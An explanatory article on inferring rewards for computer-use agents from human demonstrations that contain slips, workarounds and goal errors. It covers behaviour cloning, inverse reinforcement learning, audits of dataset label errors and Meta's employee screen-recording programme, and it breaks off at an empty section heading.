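# Learning rewards for computer-use agents from human demonstrations that contain slips, workarounds and goal errors

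## What does it mean to learn a reward from recordings of people using computers?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer through the same interface a person would use, by reading the screen and clicking, typing and scrolling. Earlier automation tools, from the 1990s to the 2010s, replayed fixed sequences of coordinates and failed when a button moved (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*). Current agents are built on large models that take in both images and text. Anthropic made one public in late 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025.

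Many computer-use agents learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of people doing computer tasks. Each recording is a sequence of screens and actions, often with a written instruction. But people misclick, take detours out of habit, and sometimes carefully do the wrong task, and an agent that copies the recording copies all of that too. Reward learning instead uses the recording to infer a score for what the person was trying to achieve, then trains the agent to earn a high score using whatever actions work. How well this can work depends on where the score comes from and what the method assumes about human error.

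An office worker gets an email asking her to file the costs of a trip to Lisbon and charge them to the training cost centre. She opens the expense program and aims for "Add expense" in a menu, but hits "Add note", the item below it. She presses Ctrl+Z and tries again. Her manager will want totals by category, so she exports the lines to a spreadsheet and adds them up there, although the program has a built-in report that produces the same table. The report used to crash, and she never went back to it after it was fixed two years ago. Then she charges the trip to the sales cost centre, because she skimmed the email and thought the trip was a client visit.

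Choosing the wrong menu item is a slip, an action that differs from what the person intended. A slip in pointing is called a misclick. Using the spreadsheet is a workaround, a deliberate departure from the designed procedure to get past an obstacle. The obstacle is now gone, but she still uses the spreadsheet out of habit. Her choice of cost centre is a mistake, because she did what she intended but acted on a wrong belief. It is also a goal error, because the belief was about what she was supposed to achieve.

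### From a recording to state-action pairs

*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how raw recordings were turned into AgentNet, a public collection of 22,625 human demonstrations. The recording tool captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which is a machine-readable list of the buttons and fields on the screen. A typical task produces thousands of low-level events, too many to train on efficiently, so rules reduce them to a shorter list of actions. The rules treat a mouse movement as the lead-up to a click or drag and keep only the movement's start and end. They merge successive turns of the scroll wheel into one scroll and consecutive key presses into one string of text, and they turn a combination such as Ctrl+C into a single "hotkey" action. The resulting demonstrations average 18.6 steps per task.

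Each step then needs a frame showing the screen before the person acted. A frame from the moment of the click could reveal the action, because the cursor may already be on the button. Wang and colleagues therefore start from when the mouse began to move and search backwards for the last visually distinct frame. They use that frame as the state and the click as the action. A final frame with a "terminate" action ends the sequence.

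A second pipeline, *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also shrinks the raw log. The paper includes a raw log excerpt in which a user types "github" into a search box, producing twelve events in about 0.7 seconds, a press and a release for each letter. The parser merges such a run into one typing action. It also applies Backspace presses, so the cleaned log holds only the final text and no trace of typos the user corrected.

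So some of the office worker's errors would never reach an agent. If she typed "Lisbno" and fixed it, that pipeline would record "Lisbon". It would keep her misclick, as a click followed by a hotkey, but would probably lose the best evidence that it was a misclick, which is the cursor's path towards "Add expense" and its drift in the last moment. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to this loss in *CUA-Suite*, and their dataset of about 10,000 tasks keeps continuous video at 30 frames per second along with timed cursor traces. Any of these pipelines would record the spreadsheet detour as a series of competent steps, and the wrong cost centre as one ordinary click.

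### Policy, reward and behaviour cloning

A policy is the rule a person or agent uses to choose an action in each situation, expressed formally as a probability distribution over actions. Wang and colleagues write theirs as P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ), the probability of the next action aᵢ given the instruction I and all the screens and actions up to that point. The history matters because a single screenshot leaves out much of the computer's state. Hu and colleagues list application memory, files and network state among the things an agent may be unable to see directly.

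A reward is a numerical score for an action or an outcome. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward, Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The standard reward for computer tasks is very sparse, with 1 if the task ends in success and 0 at every earlier step.

Behaviour cloning doesn't use a reward. The developer trains the model to make each recorded action a more probable in the situation x where it was recorded, by minimising the average of −log π(a | x), where π is the policy. This is ordinary supervised learning, and Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it doesn't assume the actions were optimal. When people make errors, this has the advantage that the method doesn't depend on a theory of the demonstrator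 that could be wrong, but it also leaves the method with no way to tell a good action from a bad one. If the worker's recording is used unedited, the model learns to click "Add note" on that screen just as it learns every other step.

In *PRO-CUA*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) call filtered behaviour cloning the most common way to train computer-use agents. Developers keep the task runs that ended in success, whether a person or another agent produced them, and train the agent to imitate those runs. Because the filter accepts or rejects whole runs, a misclick in the middle of a successful run stays in the training data.

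Cloning has another weakness that doesn't depend on the demonstrator's quality. One wrong step can take the agent to a screen that no demonstrator ever visited, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to go wrong again. Hu and colleagues cite the classic bound, under which an agent that errs with probability ε per step over H steps can have a worst-case loss that grows as H²ε rather than Hε. For a task of AgentNet's average length, H²ε is nearly nineteen times Hε. In principle, a reward helps because it can rank the actions available on a screen that nobody recorded.

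### Inverse reinforcement learning and the Boltzmann formula

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward a person was pursuing from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on recovering the objective behind optimal behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL under that name in 2000.

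Inferring a reward from actions requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions, called the human model. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a demonstrator as a reward plus a planning algorithm that computes what to do given that reward. Only the resulting behaviour is visible. Early work assumed a perfect planner, so that every recorded action was the best one available. Under that assumption, a single misclick would count as proof that the person wanted whatever she clicked.

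The field soon moved to a softer assumption, the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β · Q(s, b))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions and makes the probabilities add up to one. The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β goes to infinity the probability of choosing the best action approaches one.

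Suppose that, for someone who wants to file an expense, "Add expense" has value 2, "Add note" has value 1 (it costs an undo) and "Delete claim" has value 0. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| β | Add expense | Add note | Delete claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

The relative likelihood of two actions depends only on the difference in their values. One action is exp(β × difference) times as likely as the other, so the model predicts that people often make errors that lose little value and rarely make errors that lose a lot. It has no term for where items are on the screen.

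IRL then uses the formula in reverse, to infer the reward from the recorded steps. The probability of a whole recording under a candidate reward is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and Bayes' rule turns that into a degree of belief in the candidate. For the office worker, one candidate is that she wants to file an expense, and another is that she wants to write a note (the same values, with the 2 and the 1 swapped). Her click on "Add note" is exp(β) times as likely if she wants to write a note. At β = 1 that factor is about 2.7, which the rest of the recording easily outweighs. At β = 5 it is 148, so her undo and her second attempt still count against the note but have much more to outweigh.

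Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise erring toward a lower β. They also observe that much earlier work left β out, which implicitly sets it to 1. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the formula as doubling β, so a β of 1 has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. To estimate β, they propose a calibration phase in which people act on a reward the experimenter already knows, so that β is the only unknown left to fit.

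Two difficulties remain even when β is known. First, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust count among the foundational problems of the field. For example, if the reward is zero for everything, any behaviour is optimal. Second, real people may not fit the formula. Shah and colleagues stress that human errors are systematic, while the Boltzmann model treats them as noise around the best choice. A mismatch between the assumed human model and how people act is called misspecification.

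IRL has still found practical use. Rawat and Rust cite a system for Google Maps that used a 360-million-parameter model to infer route preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They know of no larger published application to a real-world problem. But driving routes suit the method well, because the map is known and there are only a few possible turns at each junction.

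### Three routes from a demonstration to a reward

The simplest way to get a reward from a demonstration is to score agreement with it. A match reward is 1 when the agent's action equals the recorded human action and 0 otherwise. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The model samples a group of candidate actions for one recorded screen, and a rule compares each candidate with the demonstrator's action, checking the type of action, any text typed and the position of the click. Many systems use a weighted sum of these part scores instead of a strict 1 or 0. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With 1-or-0 rewards, if two candidates out of eight match, each of the two gets an adjusted reward of about +1.7 and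 each of the other six gets about −0.6, including any that would have done the task equally well another way.

The second route is to use a judge model, either a process reward model that scores each step or an outcome reward model that scores whether the whole task was completed. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for such judges, both verdicts are 0 or 1. The step judge used by He and colleagues receives the instruction, the action history, a proposed action and a screenshot with the target marked, and judges whether the action advances the task. It has to decide without seeing the result, because nobody executes the candidate actions. For outcomes, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes asking "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" and scoring execution separately. The two scores can differ, for example when an agent does everything right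 but the claim remains unfiled because the expense server is down.

A judge can be built without human recordings, as when He and colleagues prompt existing vision-language models. But developers who train a judge often use demonstrations as the examples of success. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained an outcome judge partly on AgentNet's 22,625 human recordings, which they treated as successes because the annotators had recorded them as such. For failures, they had a vision-language model write a plausible instruction that the recording did not satisfy. The judge reached 84.7 per cent accuracy on their benchmark. A judge can also be trained to predict the match reward. *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (2025) describes a step judge whose training labels come from comparing a model's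 action with the recorded one. A click counts as correct if it lands within 14 per cent of the screen distance of the recorded point, or inside the same on-screen element after the element's boundary is generously enlarged.

IRL proper would take the same recordings, adopt an explicit model of the human, and search for the reward that best explains what people did. Kiseleva and Grotov (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, connected IRL with user behaviour years before the present agents existed. Most current systems instead use a match reward or a judge, but most of the theory about demonstrators who err concerns IRL. Hu and colleagues sort the rewards in their survey into rule-based scores, language-model judges and learned rewards, without a separate category for IRL. He and colleagues say step-level rewards are mostly comparisons with an expert's action.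 In the IRL work on demonstrators who err, Shah and colleagues ran their experiments in small navigation grids, as did Ghosal and colleagues for most of theirs.

The amount of computation required is probably a large part of the reason. Classical IRL has to solve the planning problem again for every candidate reward, and Rawat and Rust say that the computation for a single pass of the simplest method is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A full-HD screen alone has about two million places to click. Newer estimators use neural networks to avoid the explicit planning, so this may change.

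Practice is closer to theory than the terms imply, because a match reward also contains a model of the human, even if it is unstated. The reward treats the recorded action as right and every other action as wrong, which is the Boltzmann model with β at infinity and one best action per screen. A judge that learns from recordings presumed successful relies on the weaker assumption that people may take detours but do finish the task they were given. IRL research examines what happens when such assumptions are false.

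### What the office worker meant

In the misclick, she meant to click "Add expense", so "learning the intent" is easy to define. A reward that captured this intent would give no credit for opening the note field, and an agent trained on it would go straight to the right item. Ctrl+Z should still be useful to the agent, since it will need a way back when it opens the wrong thing by mistake.

The spreadsheet is harder to interpret, because she did mean to export it. She wanted a table of totals, and if that was all she needed, the reward should be for producing the table, and the agent can use the built-in report instead. But the manager may want a file he can edit. In that case the spreadsheet is part of the goal, and an agent that uses the built-in report has failed. Learning her intent means working out whether the spreadsheet was part of her goal or only a means to it, and her recording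 looks the same in both cases.

She had two conflicting intentions when she chose the cost centre. She meant to charge sales, but she also meant to follow the email, which specified training. An agent that learns the narrower intention will have learned something true about her, but it will misfile the trip. To learn the broader one, a system has to tie the reward to the request and attribute the wrong click to her mistaken belief about what the request was. Her actions don't reveal the mistake, since she neither hesitated nor went back. Only the email reveals it, and the email may not be in the data. Wang and colleagues have annotators submit the task instruction with the recording, but if she had written the instruction in her own words, she would have written sales.

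## What errors do people make at a computer, and how many reach the training data?

The office worker's three errors fit a classification that psychologists had developed by 1990. It sorts errors by cause, which suits reward learning because a misclick and a misread email need different treatment. Error rates are harder to find. In the early 1990s, observers counted errors in offices while people worked. For the recordings that train computer-use agents, the most specific percentages come from two audits of one collection of phone tasks. Both audits mix human errors with faults the person may not have caused.

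### Slips, lapses and mistakes

In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), Donald Norman sorted slips by the point at which the action went wrong. Some slips begin while the person is forming an intention. In a mode error, she misjudges the program's state, as when she types a sentence with Caps Lock on. In a description error, she pictures the target too loosely and does the right thing to the wrong object, such as dragging a file into a folder with a similar name. In a capture error, a familiar routine replaces the intended action. For example, someone who means to save a copy under a new name presses Ctrl+S out of habit and overwrites the original. A person can also perform the right action at the wrong moment, such as typing before the text field is active.

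The office worker's misclick is simpler than any of these, and in models of pointing error, such misses depend mainly on the target's size and distance. Capture errors make rewards harder to infer because they lean towards whatever the person does most often, rather than scattering at random around the best action. A method that treats errors as noise can therefore mistake a strong habit for a strong preference.

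James Reason kept Norman's category of slips in *Human Error* (1990) and added lapses. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to attach a file before sending an email. A recording of a lapse may contain only sensible actions, with a step missing.

Reason drew on the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who had distinguished three levels at which people control their actions. At the skill level, they act smoothly and with little attention. At the rule level, they recognise a situation and apply a stored rule. At the knowledge level, no rule fits, so they must reason from their understanding of how the system works. Reason placed slips and lapses at the skill level and split mistakes between the other two. The office worker's choice of cost centre was a rule-based mistake. "Client visits go to sales" is presumably a good rule in her company, but she applied it to a trip that wasn't a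 client visit. If she had been new to the expense program and had guessed wrongly what a cost centre was, the same click would have been a knowledge-based mistake.

MeasuringU, a usability research firm that applies Norman's distinction between slips and mistakes to interfaces, counts a wrong goal as a mistake even when the person achieves it.

All these categories describe causes, but a recording contains only behaviour. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, called the visible form of an error its phenotype and the cause its genotype. One phenotype can have several genotypes. The click on "Add note" could have come from a missed target, a habit of adding notes, or a belief that expenses are entered as notes.

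| Kind | What went wrong | Example | What the recording contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclick | The hand missed | Hits "Add note" below "Add expense" | A wrong click, often with a correction after it |
| Capture error | A practised routine took over | Presses Ctrl+S instead of "Save as" | A fluent and very common action |
| Lapse | The person forgot a step | Sends an email without its attachment | Sensible actions with one missing |
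| Rule-based mistake | The person misjudged the situation or had a bad rule | Charges the Lisbon trip to sales | A fluent sequence with a wrong result |
| Knowledge-based mistake | The person misunderstood the system | Deletes a shared file, thinking it is a private copy | Often exploration and pauses, sometimes a wrong result |
| Workaround | Perhaps nothing | Adds up totals in a spreadsheet | A longer route to a good result |

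### Workarounds

Reason put deliberate departures from procedure, including workarounds, in a separate category called violations, and noted that they are not necessarily blameworthy. He was mainly concerned with hazardous industry, so the word sounds too harsh for a workaround such as exporting a spreadsheet.

The office worker's spreadsheet was the best method she had until someone repaired the built-in report. Recordings from the week before the repair and the week after could show exactly the same clicks. The later one comes close to a rule-based mistake, since she is applying an outdated rule ("for totals, export the lines"). But her manager still gets correct totals, and she would probably be surprised if anyone called it an error.

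People also choose different methods when no obstacle forces them to. In *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (1983), Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell studied skilled users editing text and described each user by goals, elementary operations, methods, and selection rules for choosing among methods. To reach a word further down the page, one user may search for it and another may scroll. Their keystroke-level model predicts how long an expert will take over a task by adding up the times of keystrokes, pointing movements and mental pauses. The model can estimate how many seconds a detour adds, but because it assumes the expert makes no errors, it can't predict how often people slip.

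### Error rates in office work

Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992), in *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, observed 174 clerical workers from 12 companies during their normal work. They measured expertise in three ways: how long a person had worked with computers, how many programs they knew, and how much of the day they spent at the computer. The results varied with the measure. Except for knowledge errors, experts did not make fewer errors than novices, contrary to what most people assumed, but they spent less time handling the errors they made.

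In *Error handling in office work with computers*, much the same research group observed a larger sample of 198 clerical employees in 11 companies and seven small firms in Germany (Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues, 1993). They analysed 1,155 errors that two independent raters had assigned to the same class, or nearly six per person. The employees spent about 10 per cent of their computer time handling errors. Although most of the work was routine, they sought help from advisers, co-workers, manuals or on-screen help for more than 11 per cent of the errors. The amount of help and time they needed varied with the kind of error.

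Screen recordings can miss both the knowledge-based mistakes that people need help to fix and the advice that fixes them. When a clerk asks a colleague which button to press, the recorder captures a pause and then the right click, so anyone who later reads the log will see a slow but competent user.

These figures describe office software from more than thirty years ago, and they count errors per person and per hour. Estimating the errors in a training set requires a rate per recorded step. If people spend 10 per cent of their time handling errors, error handling doesn't necessarily take up 10 per cent of their steps, because they can spend some of that time thinking or talking. A dataset can have mostly correct steps and still have an error in a large share of its tasks, because low rates per step add up over a long task. AgentNet's tasks, at 18.6 steps each, come to about 421,000 steps.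 As an illustration, if people slipped on 1 per cent of those steps, and slips were independent, there would be about 4,200 slips, and about 17 per cent of the tasks would contain at least one. At 5 per cent per step, about 61 per cent would.

### What the collectors asked for

Earlier datasets commonly required "gold" demonstrations, in which every step was correct. Wang and colleagues dropped that rule for AgentNet. They argue that the rule limits a model's ability to notice and recover from errors, and that a recorded error is useful if it can be identified. They use a model to look for faulty steps before training.

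The gold rule is less strict than it sounds. It can remove visible slips, because an annotator who hits the wrong item knows it and can start again, but it does little about errors she doesn't notice. Someone who has misread the instruction believes that all her steps are correct, and a person who always exports to a spreadsheet has no reason to see that as a mistake. A rule of this kind therefore makes slips rarer, and the errors that remain are mostly ones that look deliberate.

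AgentNet's other rules also shaped its contents. The annotators came from crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies and worked on their own computers, so the recordings include some of their personal habits and settings. They were given a list of about 200 applications and websites and encouraged to show complex workflows. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than five. A minimum length is a sensible way to get difficult tasks, but it also gives annotators a reason not to take the shortest route, and some detours in the data may exist because longer recordings were more likely to be accepted.

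Annotators could review and edit a recording before submitting it. Reviewers then labelled every task as rejected, ok, good or excellent, based on the clarity of its goal, its diversity and its complexity. These criteria don't cover whether the individual steps were correct, so a task with two misclicks could still be labelled excellent.

AMEX, a smaller collection of Android recordings, also allowed its annotators to make mistakes. By contrast, the ScaleCUA dataset combined automated agents with human experts, and CUA-Suite used expert demonstrators.

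If the office findings carry over, hiring experts will reduce one kind of error and leave most of the others. Prümper and colleagues found that experts did better only on knowledge errors, so an expert's recording should contain fewer wrong guesses about how the software works. It may contain just as many slips, but these should be shorter because experts deal with them faster. A wrong click followed at once by Ctrl+Z is easier to recognise and cut than a minute of wandering through menus. Experts may also make more capture errors, because these depend on well-practised routines and experts have more of them.

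The processing that can erase a corrected typo leaves lapses, workarounds and goal errors almost unchanged, because no single step in them looks faulty.

### What the AndroidControl audits counted

AndroidControl is a collection of recordings of people doing tasks on Android phones. Wang and colleagues count 15,283 tasks in it, averaging 5.5 steps each. Developers use it to train agents and to test whether they pick the recorded action. Two groups have reported how much of it is wrong, and their figures seem far apart.

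Yang and colleagues put the errors in action types and coordinates at roughly 20 per cent. This is probably a share of steps, since action types and coordinates describe individual steps. An action-type error would be a label such as "swipe" where a click is needed, and a coordinate error would be a point that misses the target element. They corrected the labels for a new test set and use 398 samples from it.

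*AndroidControl-Curated* (Leung, Xi and Zuo, 2025) gives a figure almost twice as high. It reports wrong ground truth, meaning that the recorded action is incorrect, in 37.63 per cent of samples. Another 24.13 per cent have an unclear task and 8.12 per cent have several valid actions, for a total of about 70 per cent. The paper's introduction says that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is flawed, so the two figures can't be shares of the same total.

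We can work out what the percentages refer to from how they searched for flaws. They ran three strong agents on the benchmark and reviewed only the samples that all three got wrong, reasoning that a task every agent fails is probably flawed. A language model then assigned a cause to each failure and proposed a correction, and human experts checked a large random sample of its proposals.

The share of flawed samples therefore can't be larger than the share that the best agent failed. Qwen3-VL-235B, the best of the three on the benchmark's hard subset, failed 38.8 per cent of samples there under the original scoring, and 28.3 per cent under a more lenient scoring that Leung and colleagues applied before their search. A total of 70 per cent exceeds both limits, and 37.63 per cent alone exceeds the limit under the lenient scoring.

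The percentages are almost certainly shares of the pool that all three agents failed. A diagram of the procedure has labels of about 30 and about 20 per cent of all samples, which fits, because 70 per cent of a 30 per cent pool is 21 per cent of the whole. On that reading the figures convert as follows:

| Flaw | Share of the pool | Approximate share of all samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ground truth | 37.63% | 11% |
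| Unclear task | 24.13% | 7% |
| Several valid actions | 8.12% | 2% |
| Total | 69.88% | 21% |

So the comparison between the audits reverses when only wrong labels are counted, with about 11 per cent in one against 20 per cent in Yang and colleagues'. The first audit's total of 21 per cent is close to 20 only by coincidence, because it includes unclear instructions and alternative actions, whereas Yang and colleagues' figure covers only action types and coordinates.

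The 11 per cent figure is probably too low. Leung and colleagues dealt with many problems of position by changing the scoring, so they did not count those as wrong labels. Their search also misses any wrong label that an agent reproduces, which makes it worse at finding habitual errors than one-off ones. One of the three agents, InfiGUI-R1, had trained on more than 31,000 samples of the original AndroidControl, so it could have learned any error the annotators made regularly. A sample on which it repeated such an error would have counted as a success.

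Even at the lower rate, with 11 per cent of steps wrong, about 47 per cent of tasks would contain a wrong step, assuming 5.5 steps per task and independent errors. At 20 per cent, the figure would be 71 per cent. Real errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would lower both figures.

### How much of it is human error?

A wrong label is not necessarily a human error. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the task is to find literature-related art in an app called Artsy. The search results are already on the screen, but the recorded action is a swipe to the left. The person may have swiped by accident or to look for more results, or the recording software may have attached the swipe to the wrong screenshot, and the label would be the same in each case.

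The next screenshot would often help to distinguish misclicks from logging errors. After a misclick, the phone does something the person didn't want, and a correction usually follows. If the log shows a tap on empty space but the next screenshot shows the intended menu open, the person probably tapped the menu and the software logged the wrong position. In that case, a developer should correct the coordinates and keep the step. A misclick's coordinates are already accurate, so the developer has to decide what to infer from the action about the person's aim.

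Vague instructions are a different kind of error, made by whoever wrote the task. Leung and colleagues cite an instruction to get inspiration from literature artwork by a named artist on DeviantArt, with no hint of where in the app to look. They corrected it by telling the agent to explore the "Daily Deviations" section. This makes the test fairer but also puts part of the route into the goal. A reward learner that uses the corrected instruction will infer that the person wanted to visit that section, when she may have wanted only the artwork.

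In some samples, neither the demonstrator nor the agent made an error. For example, a task in a cooking app asks for a venison goulash recipe, and the recorded action is to type the text. An agent that first taps the search bar fails the test, though the tap is also a good step. By the conversion above, only about 2 per cent of all samples fall into this class. That must underestimate how often alternatives exist, because reviewers saw a sample only if none of the three agents chose the recorded action.

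Results on Yang and colleagues' corrected test set suggest how large the effect could be. GPT-5, paired with a separate model for locating elements, matched the recorded action on 61.3 per cent of steps when given only the overall goal, and on 86.2 per cent when also given an instruction for the current step. Human error can't account for much of this 25-point gap, because the labels had already been corrected. Some of the gap comes from bad plans by the agent and some from good plans that differed from the person's, in unknown proportions. Wang and colleagues try to avoid counting good alternatives as mismatches in their test set, AgentNetBench, by accepting several actions at each step.

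The scoring rule produced more apparent failures than the wrong labels did. Under the original rule, an agent's tap had to land very near the recorded point. When Leung and colleagues accepted a tap anywhere inside the same element, the success rates of five agents on the hard subset rose by between 6.9 and 11.5 points. Correcting the tasks and labels added another 3.1 to 6.2 points. The two effects aren't fully separated, because Qwen3-VL-235B's score for choosing the right type of action also rose by more than 15 points at the stage that was supposed to change only how position was scored. That score hardly moved for the other four agents, and the scoring change still had the larger effect on their success rates. Exactly where a person's finger lands on a large button is accidental, not an error or a preference, so a reward shouldn't depend on it.

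It is less certain whether the wrong labels do much damage in training. Leung and colleagues began their audit because training on more of the benchmark sometimes made their agents less accurate, which they blame on the labels. Their own agent, Magma-R1, trained on 2,400 curated samples and scored 75.3 per cent on the corrected hard subset, while InfiGUI-R1, trained on 31,000 original samples, scored 70.7 per cent. But Magma-R1 also had a different reward and a more even balance of action types, and its training samples came from the curated collection, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cleaner labels.

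Both audits cover phones, where people tap and swipe, so the rates could be quite different on a desktop with a mouse and small menus. Neither audit records whether the annotator pursued the wrong goal from the start. If the annotator misread a clear instruction, the reviewers would probably have put the result under "wrong ground truth", along with slips and logging faults.

### Recording ordinary work at Meta

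All of these collections consist of commissioned tasks. But in April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of approved applications and websites (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). A memo told staff they could help just by doing their daily work. Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers, and that the models handled dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts badly.

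Employees objected to the programme, the Model Capability Initiative, at once. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, telling an employee that there was no way to opt out on a work laptop. Meta did not run the programme in Europe because of privacy and labour protections there. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 employees later signed a petition to scrap it. Some worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details.

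In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, and Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* adds that they could ask for a full exemption. Later that month Meta paused the whole programme because an engineer had discovered that people across the company could reach sensitive data, including private conversations, as Stan (2026) reported on 23 June in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. In mid-September Business Standard still described the programme as suspended. Meta said that it had not cancelled the programme and indicated that participation would be optional if it came back. The company has not said whether it trained any model on the data it collected in those two months.

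If the programme had continued, its recordings would probably have contained more habits and workarounds than AgentNet does. Neither source includes a measured comparison, so this expectation rests on how each kind of recording is made. People develop workarounds for obstacles, usually ones they have met more than once. The office worker exports her expenses because the report crashed on days when she needed the totals. An annotator who opens an expense program for the first time to record a 20-step task has no such history. She may be clumsy, but she will probably try the route the designers intended. An employee in her fifth year has a settled routine for every form she fills in, and some of those routines avoid faults the software no longer has.

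Ordinary work also lacks the checks that commissioned work has. Nobody at Meta was going to reject a recording of ordinary work for being unclear or too short. People switch between tasks, answer messages and come back having lost their place, which makes lapses and capture errors more likely. Commissioned tasks have a clear beginning and end, and the annotator can usually give them her full attention.

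Being recorded can also make people behave less naturally. Bosworth advised staff with privacy concerns that it might be best not to check personal email on their work computers. A 30-minute pause in recording leaves a gap in the log, which could then lack the start or end of a task. The sensitive work would be missing, and so might the person's reasons for a later action.

Meta's stated purpose required recording some habits. A model that is bad at dropdown menus can learn from watching thousands of people use them, whatever those people were trying to achieve. Keyboard shortcuts are good habits too. But the same stream of clicks also contains bad habits, such as an obsolete export to a spreadsheet, and both kinds can be practised and quick.

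Goal errors would be the hardest to find, because people doing their daily work don't write down each task before they start it. A commissioned recording comes with a one-sentence task description, and even a badly written one gives a reviewer something to compare with the result. If the office worker had been at Meta that spring, the data would have included the email about Lisbon only if one of the occasional screenshots had captured it.

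## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded for matching the human's action?

If the training data contain many people's recordings of the same screen, the average match reward for an action equals the share of people who took it. The agent therefore gets the most reward by always taking the most common action. Behaviour cloning on the same recordings instead produces an agent that takes each action, including slips, as often as people did.

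### Matching and cloning on one screen

Let q(a | s) be the share of demonstrators who took action a on screen s. If the developer scores the agent against one of their recordings, picked at random, action a matches with probability q(a | s), and that is its expected reward. A policy π then earns

Σₐ π(a | s) · q(a | s)

The expected reward is an average of each action's share of the human demonstrations, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing that action. This average can't exceed the largest share, so the best policy puts all its probability on the most common action.

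Cloning minimises −Σₐ q(a | s) log π(a | s) instead. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes this loss as the entropy of q plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to π. Training can't change the entropy, which measures how varied people's actions were. The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, so the loss is lowest when π equals q.

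The figures in this example are invented. On the screen where the office worker needs her totals, 60 per cent of people export to a spreadsheet, 35 per cent use the built-in report and 5 per cent misclick.

| Action | Share of people, and expected match reward | Cloned agent | Agent that maximises the match reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to a spreadsheet | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Use the built-in report | 35% | 35% | 0% |
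| Misclick | 5% | 5% | 0% |

A cloned agent that slips on 5 per cent of steps has a 62 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) of slipping at least once in a 19-step task, which is about AgentNet's average length. The agent that maximises the match reward makes no misclicks, but it exports every time.

The agent avoids the misclick only because the misclick is rare. For the same reason, it would not learn a good shortcut that only 5 per cent of people know. If a button moved as the page loaded and most people clicked the wrong thing, the agent would learn to click the wrong thing too. Small changes in the share of people who choose each action can also reverse which one the agent learns. If 48 per cent used the report and 47 per cent exported, the agent would never export.

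The 62 per cent figure applies to an agent that samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned. Developers often have the agent take its most probable output instead, a setting called temperature 0, which Yang and colleagues used in their tests. At temperature 0 the cloned agent would also export every time, though this is only approximate because real agents produce an action one token at a time. Cloning would still have preserved the information that a third of people used the report.

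Ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on one action partly because the agent learns from its own samples, so it gets more practice at whatever it already does often. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this feedback loop and remove it by dividing each reward by the policy's probability of the outcome. The policy then learns to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. Applying their rule to the match reward gives exactly the cloning update, because the expected rewards are the shares q. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the match reward therefore differs from cloning only in that it multiplies each action's update by the probability the policy already gives that action.

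Their equations also imply that if match-reward training starts from the cloned agent, the agent's probability of using the built-in report at first falls faster than its probability of misclicking, even though the report has the higher reward. Both rewards are below the average, and the agent tries the report seven times as often, so it has more chances to learn not to use it.

Zhou and colleagues measured how varied agents' actions were on 54 screens from tasks outside the training set. Their starting agent chose among the equivalent of 2.4 equally likely actions per screen. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 1.9, and supervised training on successful runs raised it to 3.1. Both changes fit the theory, but their reinforcement learning rewarded task success, and their supervised data came from a search that deliberately kept different actions.

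### When no two screens are the same

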